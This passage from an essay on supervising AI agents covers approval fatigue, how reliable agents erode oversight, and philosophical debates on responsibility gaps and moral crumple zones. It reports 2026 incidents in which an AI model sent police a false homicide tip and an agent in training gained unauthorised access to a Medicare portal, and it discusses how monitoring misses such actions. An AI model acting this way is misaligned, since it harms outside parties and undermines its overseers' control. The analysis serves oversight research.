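Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because the two groups may have had different users and tasks, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

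People did better in a browser game where players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players caught about two-thirds of the threats across 40,000 plays. The players chose to take part and, unlike Anthropic's testers, probably expected threats, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

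The command that divided players most, which about 46% approved, would have displayed a settings file. Some developers keep passwords or access keys in that file, while others keep nothing sensitive there. The right answer depended on facts about the developer's computer that the game did not show, so concentrating harder would not have helped. A supervisor who approves a dangerous action may likewise be attentive but lack the information to judge it.

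There are also signs of more active supervision. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts, and users see far fewer plans than permission requests. The rejections don't prove that users judged the plans well, but they make it unlikely that most users approved them automatically.

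In Anthropic's February data, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

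The data only partly support that. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which is what a supervisor ought to do. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A higher interruption rate is evidence that someone is paying attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one likely reason approvals become routine. Ahmed and colleagues contrast it with the opposite error, rejecting a generally accurate system after seeing it fail once. They also describe alert fatigue, in which medical staff who receive too many warnings stop responding to the important ones. The decline among Anthropic's testers after 50 requests looks similar. Ahmed and colleagues bring together findings from medicine, journalism,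 defence and other fields but add no measurements of their own, and their account of how one risk leads to another still needs testing.

### Supervising an agent that is usually right

Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when an agent nearly always succeeds and because its rare failures are harder to notice. Their fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory shows why failures can be hard to notice, but it can't confirm the point about complacency because it doesn't compare reliable agents with unreliable ones.

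The laboratory's team sets its agents standard tasks, runs them under fixed conditions and studies the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously. This is how it caught the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group, a result the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team had designed the task, knew the accepted method and had set aside time to read the logs. A manager who uses an agent to save time may have none of these advantages.

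Labelling a fly's leg movements shows how an expert can supervise without reading everything. The agent has to turn the leg's position into a speed, smooth out the noise, and label the leg as planted when the speed is below 20 and swinging when it is above. A trained classifier might also work, but the researcher can see the cutoff as a line on a graph and check the labels against it.

The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, since a grooming fly moves its legs too. The agent therefore has to match the speeds with a second file that records when the fly was walking. The researcher can check on the same graph whether the walking periods line up with the movement. Checking the graph takes far less time than reading a log, but it misses errors too small to see there, such as the one-frame shift.

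The freight manager has a similar problem with rare errors. Suppose that each week the agent makes one dangerous unflagged decision, and the manager reviews the 60 flagged actions and a random 180 of the unflagged ones. The manager would see a dangerous unflagged decision about once every 16 weeks, after reviewing roughly 3,900 actions. The manager would struggle to stay alert for that long and would get little practice in recognising the danger.

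A more reliable agent may still be the safer choice. If an agent makes ten dangerous decisions a week and its supervisor catches half, five get through. If a better agent makes one and its supervisor misses it, one does. The company has reduced the harm, but the supervisor has less practical control over what remains. Someone who looked only at the second supervisor's record would see that the supervisor missed the week's only dangerous decision.

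### Time to detect and time to disclose

If no one stops a harmful action in time, discovering it quickly can still allow others to limit the damage. Two incidents in 2026 went unreported to the affected agencies for nearly three months. In both, the developer itself was running the agent, in testing or training, so it did not have to rely on a customer to notice the problem.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. A supervisor could therefore predict little about which site the model would visit or what it would do there.

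*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, and that the tip did not seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip was sent and so less than three weeks after discovering it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the police were told, described the practical impact of this group of incidents as minimal.

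On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal model in training, without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) says OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records.

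According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing older activity because of a separate incident at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, almost four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the access.

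Detection is slow partly because there are so many records to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for other cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person spending 2 minutes on each would have needed more than 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. An earlier, smaller search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August.

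Volume doesn't explain slow disclosure in the same way, because by then the developer knows what to report. OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account. In *How we will do better for Australia*, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. A company may need time to confirm what happened, but it can send a preliminary warning before it has a full explanation. OpenAI may have had little chance of stopping the agent on 18 June, but from mid-August its staff could choose when to tell the agency.

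The Australian government was slow too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages. OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, and Services Australia informed the national cybersecurity agency four days later. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI sent the notice.

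## The argument that no one is responsible, and its critics

One argument is that if nobody could have predicted or stopped what an AI agent did, nobody deserves blame for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made an influential version of this argument about machines that learn. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, because no one had enough knowledge or control. Some critics deny that such gaps exist, and others think the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible.

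### Matthias's argument

With ordinary machines, responsibility depends on control. The manual describes what a machine does in normal use, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else because of a defect, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, people who burn their house down with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

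Machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The system had adjusted its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait. Better engineering would not prevent every such failure, because the system learns by trial and error.

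The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. When a machine learns as it operates, neither its manufacturer nor its operator has enough knowledge of, or control over, some of what it does.
3. The machine cannot bear blame.
4. Therefore, no one deserves blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.

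Matthias argues mainly for premise 2, by describing how programmers lose control in stages. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect every instruction. The knowledge in a neural network is spread across numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker can only test it. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. A software agent also acts where its maker can't see it, and the maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

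Having an expert check every output would restore some control, but it can defeat the purpose of the machine. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas, where it is useful because no experienced pathologist is available to make the diagnosis or check it.

Unlike these machines, many current agents run on models that stop learning before release. But the agents still choose their own steps and react to whatever they find, so their supervisors have a similar difficulty.

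Matthias did not think society could give up learning machines, and concluded that morality and law had to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Nearly twenty years later, The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for premise 3 and reaches a more drastic conclusion. Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has a reason for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners, but that reason could not justify it. A human who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

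The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also make choices the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that the officer is responsible when a weapon is merely unreliable. But an autonomous weapon chooses its targets, and the more it does so, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

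The remaining candidate is the machine. Sparrow argues that holding it responsible makes sense only if people can punish it, and that they can punish it only if it can suffer. Its suffering would have to matter enough that people would owe it compensation if they punished it and later found it innocent. No existing weapon is close to meeting this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would not spare a life.

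Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He thinks no one can fairly answer for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, so deploying them would wrong the people they kill. If the military simply named the commanding officer as responsible, it would wrong the officer instead.

Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument, because a commander who sends armed children into a village seems very much to blame for what happens there, even without control over each child. If so, a machine's independence does not by itself clear the officer who deployed it.

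### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps. Each gap corresponds to a different form of responsibility, and the delivery example could contain all four.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | The manager, the company and the developer each had a good excuse for not expecting the rerouting |
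| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | The manager can't tell the clinic why the vaccines went through a warm depot |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A health service that hired the freight company can't explain the loss to patients |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Everyone working on the agent thinks only about late deliveries |

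Closing one gap may leave the others open. A clear record of the agent's steps might let the manager explain the rerouting, but it would not make anyone blameworthy. The gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong, so a company can look for it in advance.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also explain why a lack of culpability matters. People who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat. As a remedy, they propose designing for meaningful human control, with its conditions of tracking and tracing.

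### Responsibility without control

Premise 1 is plausible for blame, but some other kinds of responsibility may not require control. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, but most people would be appalled if the driver called it bad luck and walked away.

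Kiener explains this reaction with strict moral answerability, which does not depend on fault. It applies to people who caused a harm and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The driver therefore owes the family an answer, even if it is only that the driver took every precaution and could not have avoided the accident.

The argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver can no longer protect the child, but can still show respect for the family by answering their questions.

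A defender of Matthias can accept all of this and still point out that the driver is not to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but nobody considers this a gap. If everyone who contributed to a harm had to answer for it, defenders of the gap would have to explain why blame was needed as well.

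Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's point about incentives is one possible explanation. A company that expects only to have to explain itself may take fewer precautions than one that expects condemnation. Kiener does allow blame when an inquiry finds fault. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how important "reactive attitudes" such as resentment are to responsibility. If resentment is essential to holding someone responsible, an explanation from a blameless person will seem a poor substitute.

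### Blame for choosing to deploy

People who can't control an agent once it is running may still be to blame for starting it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use this point against premise 2. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a system does, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A self-driving car has no operator, but its engineers may be indirectly to blame for a crash if they were negligent. Similarly, a company that used an agent to escape blame for some wrong would be to blame for setting up the scheme.

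Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are common or harmful. Peter Königs has challenged those who worry about gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be bad. Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no gap at all, because people can adapt how they hold one another responsible as new kinds of systems appear.

To assess the objection, suppose human dispatchers ruin four refrigerated loads a year and the agent ruins one. If the company tested the agent carefully before using it, and the agent ruins a load in a way that nobody had thought of, the company arguably did nothing wrong, and the loss is an accident. If the company skipped the tests, it is to blame for deploying the agent recklessly, so neither case involves blame that nobody can bear.

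Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, the technician isn't responsible and society bears the loss. He and his critics disagree about whether harm caused by learning machines is different.

Matthias addresses the objection from deployment only briefly, in footnotes. A manufacturer that failed to advertise the dangers of its lifts might be responsible for selling them, but Matthias treats that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He also sets aside statistical predictions, because knowing how most lifts perform does not rule out an error by one of them.

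This reply requires too much foresight. Someone who fires a gun into the air above a crowded square can be blameworthy without knowing whom the bullet will hit. But critics of the gap also have to be careful about how generally they describe a danger. "Software sometimes fails" is so general that everyone can foresee it, while "this agent will send this load to this depot on this day" is too specific for anyone to have foreseen. A fairer test is whether the company should have foreseen that an agent told to reduce delays might neglect a constraint nobody wrote down, because that danger is specific enough to suggest a precaution.

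Another reply is that blaming the deployer may not account for everything that went wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote the philosopher Christian List, who says the humans' total responsibility is not guaranteed to match what a person would have borne for the same act. In Sparrow's example, an officer who deployed the weapon carelessly would be guilty of carelessness, which is much less serious than deliberately killing prisoners.

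Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison the "anthropomorphic mistake". An agent that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and when a young child does something terrible, people don't try to assign as much blame as an adult would deserve. This seems right. How much blame the officer deserves should depend on what the officer did, even if the harm is out of all proportion to it. Victims may still find this unsatisfying, but that doesn't show that anyone deserves more blame.

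### Blaming the machine

Premise 3 has fewer opponents. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the phrase "no appropriate subject of punishment" for the worry that programmers, commanders and machines would all escape responsibility. The obvious challenge to the premise is a comparison with companies, which people regularly blame even though companies cannot feel pain.

According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the philosopher David Copp considers such a case, in which every member of an organisation has an excuse for a wrong. Copp finds it implausible that no one is to blame, and concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. The same reasoning could make an AI agent a moral agent whenever its human supervisors had excuses, which would be strange. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply to Copp that if the organisation can't respond to moral reasons, the natural conclusion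 is that no one is to blame.

Companies also differ from AI agents in that they have managers who can recognise a moral reason and change policy, and money to compensate victims. If the freight company blamed its agent, the clinic would receive nothing and nobody would have a reason to change the agent's instructions.

### Whether the idea of a gap makes sense

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the notion of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, although no human can bear the blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But people can have a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it, so blaming someone must be possible. The two halves of the definition therefore contradict each other.

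The argument works against that definition, but defenders of the gap can choose another. Kiener describes a gap as an absence of responsibility combined with a need for it, and people can need things they can't get. A stranded hiker needs water even if there is none. Using the word this way is not contradictory, though defenders would still have to explain the need. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the notion with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

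Da Silva's survey of the debate, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), discusses when gaps exist separately from their moral status. The distinction is useful because a harm that nobody deserves blame for may be acceptable. For example, nobody would want a company to make its agent more dangerous just so that someone could be blamed for the harm it caused.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

People might also fill a responsibility gap by volunteering. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have argued that people can make themselves responsible for something by declaring that they are. In Enoch's example, the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can and should take responsibility for it. Kiener has extended the idea to autonomous weapons, where someone in a suitable position could take responsibility for the harm the weapons cause.

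The main objection is that nobody can become responsible for a harm just by volunteering. If a stranger claimed responsibility for the ruined vaccines, the clinic would rightly be puzzled. Kiener now replies that a suitable volunteer was already answerable for the harm, because they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it. By volunteering, they permit others to single them out from everyone else who was answerable.

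This explains why an executive of the freight company, but not a stranger, could take responsibility. However, it doesn't give the volunteer any control over the agent. Promising to answer for whatever an agent does can improve safety only if the person promising can also change how the agent works or refuse to use it.

### The control gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that the argument about blame distracts from a practical problem, which they call a control gap. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. For example, an agent that handles vaccine deliveries may be unable to care about patients, but it should behave as though their vaccines matter.

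How much control an agent needs depends on how much risk it may acceptably impose on others. The people who design, deploy and regulate the agent have a duty to keep the risk within that limit.

There are four ways to close the gap:

- Turn the agent into a full moral agent.
- Give people meaningful human control over it.
- Add safety barriers, such as hard limits in software.
- Restrict where and how people may use it.

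Safety barriers and restrictions reduce the danger, so the agent needs less moral control, even though they don't make it any better at recognising moral reasons. A freight company could, for instance, keep the agent away from medical shipments.

An agent can have a control gap for months without harming anyone, so a company can find and close it before there is any harm to blame anyone for. The account is less helpful after a harm occurs. Someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and when an agent causes harm within that level, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat the harm as a blameless accident, though the clinic would still have lost $200,000.

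### When the supervisor did not choose the agent

Critics of the responsibility gap argument usually find someone to blame by looking for an earlier choice. But the freight manager may not have made that choice. The company may have bought the agent, set its permissions and told the manager to supervise it for 8 hours a week.

The objection from deployment then applies to whoever decided to use the agent. It applies to the manager only for choices the manager could make, such as how to word the instruction or which actions to check first. A manager who knew that the agent had already misrouted refrigerated cargo could be to blame for telling no one.

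Voluntary responsibility is also less convincing here, because a manager who must accept responsibility for the agent to keep a job is hardly doing so voluntarily. It may be reasonable for an employer to ask someone to supervise an agent, but signing a form can't make the manager at fault for events they had no chance to prevent.

The control-gap account remains useful because it applies whether or not the supervisor chose anything. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss organisations where bad management causes staff to make mistakes by leaving them short of supplies or under too much pressure. The staff have an excuse because the obstacle was beyond their control, and the blame may belong to those who created it. The same reasoning can excuse a manager with 8 hours to supervise 3,000 actions.

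The manager is also still answerable in Kiener's sense, because the manager gave the instruction that led to the rerouting and had some duty to guard against damaged cargo. The clinic can therefore ask what the instruction was and what checks followed, and the manager can answer without admitting fault.

### Many hands and responsibility abundance

The freight company's executives can also point to other people, including the developer and the staff who tested the agent. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, using examples such as the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the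 1980s because of a combination of faults.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had gaps in culpability long before machines could learn. AI adds more participants and makes their interactions harder to understand. In their example of automated driving, a human driver shares control with a system that one manufacturer built with software from a second company and machine learning from a third, and that learns from other drivers. Separate public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each participant may have a reasonable excuse for failing to foresee a crash.

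Kiener draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If everyone who contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against it is answerable, there is "responsibility abundance" rather than a gap. This conclusion depends on how responsibility works when several people cause one outcome, and Kiener considers three kinds of case.

In one example, an engineer called Carol and a vehicle owner called Dan each do something that would have been enough on its own to cause a crash, and both are fully answerable. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility is not like a pie, where each person's slice gets smaller as more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, neither can claim to be only half responsible for the death.

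In another version, Dan's settings cause the crash, but if they had not, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol's system was never used.

Kiener expects the third kind of case to be the most common with AI. For example, Carol's software speeds the car up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and Dan has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, although whoever contributed more may have a stronger obligation to explain and may be the right person to ask first.

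Even when many people are responsible, in practice none of them may answer for the harm. Kiener describes a dilemma in which there are too many people to hold them all responsible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The clinic might write to the manager, the executive who approved the agent, the engineer who decided which actions it would flag, the tester, the depot's managers and the developer. Each could truthfully reply that they had done what their job required and that others had contributed too. The clinic would then know more about the accident, but nobody would have paid for the vaccines or changed the agent.

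The dilemma is less severe than it appears, because there are good reasons to approach the freight company first. It chose to use the agent, can change the agent's permissions and has more money than the manager. It would be arbitrary to choose the manager instead just because the manager's name is on the approval log. An organisation can also avoid the problem by deciding, before it starts an agent, who will deal with complaints and who will pay.

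### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to formalize the dispute mathematically. They present a theorem that, above a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility among individuals satisfies four basic conditions.

Their model describes a group of people and AI agents whose actions together produce an outcome, and who in the group influences whom. If the freight manager corrects the agent, and the agent's next results affect the manager's next correction, the two form a loop. The theorem applies only to groups with a loop containing at least one person and one AI agent. If officials review an AI system's drafts but their reactions never reach the system during the same round of decisions, there is no such loop and the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the system is.

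The theorem uses two measures of autonomy, each running from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. When it is high, knowing what one believes reveals little about what the other believes. The product of the two scores is the agent's compound autonomy, so if the delivery agent scored 0.9 for executive autonomy and 0.8 for epistemic autonomy, its compound autonomy would be 0.72. When several AI agents belong to such loops, the theorem uses the lowest of their compound scores.

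The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share of responsibility exceeds the probability with which they could predict that type of outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The proof concerns an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. Attributability implies that only they can bear responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each member's ability to predict the outcome is at most 1 minus the compound autonomy, because each depends on behaviour they can't fully foresee. In the delivery example, the limit would be 0.28. Foreseeability then limits the manager and the agent to at most 28% of the responsibility each, or 56% together. Completeness requires the shares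 to add up to 100%, but the remaining 44% can't be assigned to anyone.

More generally, if the smallest such loop has *n* members and the compound autonomy is Λ, the shares can total at most *n*(1 − Λ). This maximum is below 1 when Λ is above 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. In their invented example of a trading firm with a loop of three, the shares can total up to 113.7% when the compound autonomy is 0.621. Raising it to 0.7 lowers the maximum to 90%.

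A critic concerned with blame would drop completeness. Kiener and Zimmerman deny that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided up, and in a pure accident there may be no blame to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that requiring a total below 100% only moves the threshold, but this doesn't answer someone who rejects any required total. They also note that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions.

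A critic interested in compensation would keep completeness, because the clinic needs the whole $200,000, and drop foreseeability, because someone can owe money for a loss they did not foresee. The axioms look reasonable together partly because "responsibility" covers both blame, for which foreseeability is most plausible, and payment, for which completeness is most plausible.

The arithmetic also implies that the obstacle would vanish if the delivery agent belonged to a loop of ten instead of two, because the shares could then total 280%, even though nobody could predict the agent any better. Anyone worried about the problem of many hands would expect the larger group to make accountability harder. And in a loop of two below the threshold, the manager can bear all the responsibility only if the agent's compound autonomy is zero. Otherwise the AI agent has to bear the rest, which Matthias's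 premise 3 rules out.

The proof also has problems. People can often predict an outcome because it is common, without knowing anything about the agent. A manager can be almost certain that some deliveries will be late this week, however independently the agent behaves. A calculation in the appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final limit on prediction leaves it out. The claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold also needs the extra assumption that the members' abilities to predict the outcome add up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this assumption from a theory of causation instead of deriving it from their model.

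According to the argument, more transparency or auditing can't solve the problem while autonomy stays fixed. This claim is narrower than it sounds, because a tool that helps a manager understand what the agent believes reduces the agent's epistemic autonomy by definition, and so can bring the group back below the threshold. In the model, auditing can't help if it changes only how people assign responsibility after the fact.

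Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formulas on 3,000 computer-generated groups and found the predicted threshold every time. They acknowledge that this checks whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes real organisations. They have not measured the autonomy of any agent in use, and they assume that the pattern of influence stays fixed during the analysis.

The model also leaves out people who matter in real companies. The proof that only the loop can affect some outcomes relies on the members' rules of behaviour staying the same when an outsider's action changes. But an outsider who gives the loop information or orders can change the outcome without changing those rules. The executive who bought the delivery agent and limited its supervisor to 8 hours a week would get no share of responsibility for such an outcome, although most critics of Matthias would examine that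 decision first.

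## When the nearest human takes the blame

After an accident with an automated system, people often blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The person in a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, by taking the blame despite having had only limited control over the system.

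### Elish's cases

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

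Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to "human error". The operators had made mistakes, but the accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. The plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and this crew had enough time to do it. However, neither pilot could feel the other's control inputs. The stall warning also went silent when the nose was extremely high and came back whenever a pilot began to lower it, so the right correction seemed to set off the alarm. All 228 people aboard died. American news coverage focused on the pilots,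 although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

Elish argues that official rules can leave the human as the only part of the system that can fail, but not that these people did nothing wrong. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, but the autopilot has met its standard even if the pilot can't cope. Asking for approval before a risky step may shield an AI agent from blame in the same way, because anything that goes wrong after the supervisor clicks "approve" looks like the supervisor's mistake.

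Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the press blamed the computer and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only when patients said they felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators already knew about the software error. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when the public hears about an accident before anyone has investigated it.

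Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often it applies. They also concern public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

### Liability sponges, scapegoats and deserved blame

Elish mentions in passing that operators tend to become "liability sponges". Passi and Singh apply both this term and "moral crumple zone" to people who use AI agents, without distinguishing between them. The distinction is useful because a supervisor could be one without being the other. A liability sponge absorbs legal or financial consequences, and a company might openly pay for this, for example by hiring a licensed professional to sign off on work produced by software. A moral crumple zone takes the blame, which makes the technology look sound.

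A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, and the person blamed has often made a real mistake, whereas a scapegoat is usually picked deliberately and may have had nothing to do with the harm.

Blame in a moral crumple zone can be hard to distinguish from deserved blame. An operator who could have foreseen and prevented a harm may well deserve blame for failing to do so. The blame is misplaced to the extent that it goes beyond what the operator could control, or leads people to ignore others who had more control. A supervisor can therefore be at fault and still be in a moral crumple zone.

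### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. Soon afterwards, according to Elish, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

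In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, identified the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators' finding that the driver had looked away "for an extended period", towards where the phone was.

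The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported that the software's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber had also removed some of the protection against such errors. Streetsblog USA reported that the company had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the test drivers in each car from two to one. The team running the Arizona tests had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

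Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The driver had working brakes and could have watched the road, whereas the freight manager never saw the vaccine route, so some of the blame was fair. But the driver had control only in the last few seconds. Uber had controlled the software, the braking system and the number of people in the car for months beforehand. Putting only one person in the car also made the driver's lapse more dangerous, because a second person might have noticed Herzberg. Only the driver faced criminal punishment, which doesn't match how control was divided.

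### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The victims' side sued Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party rather than the person using Autopilot.

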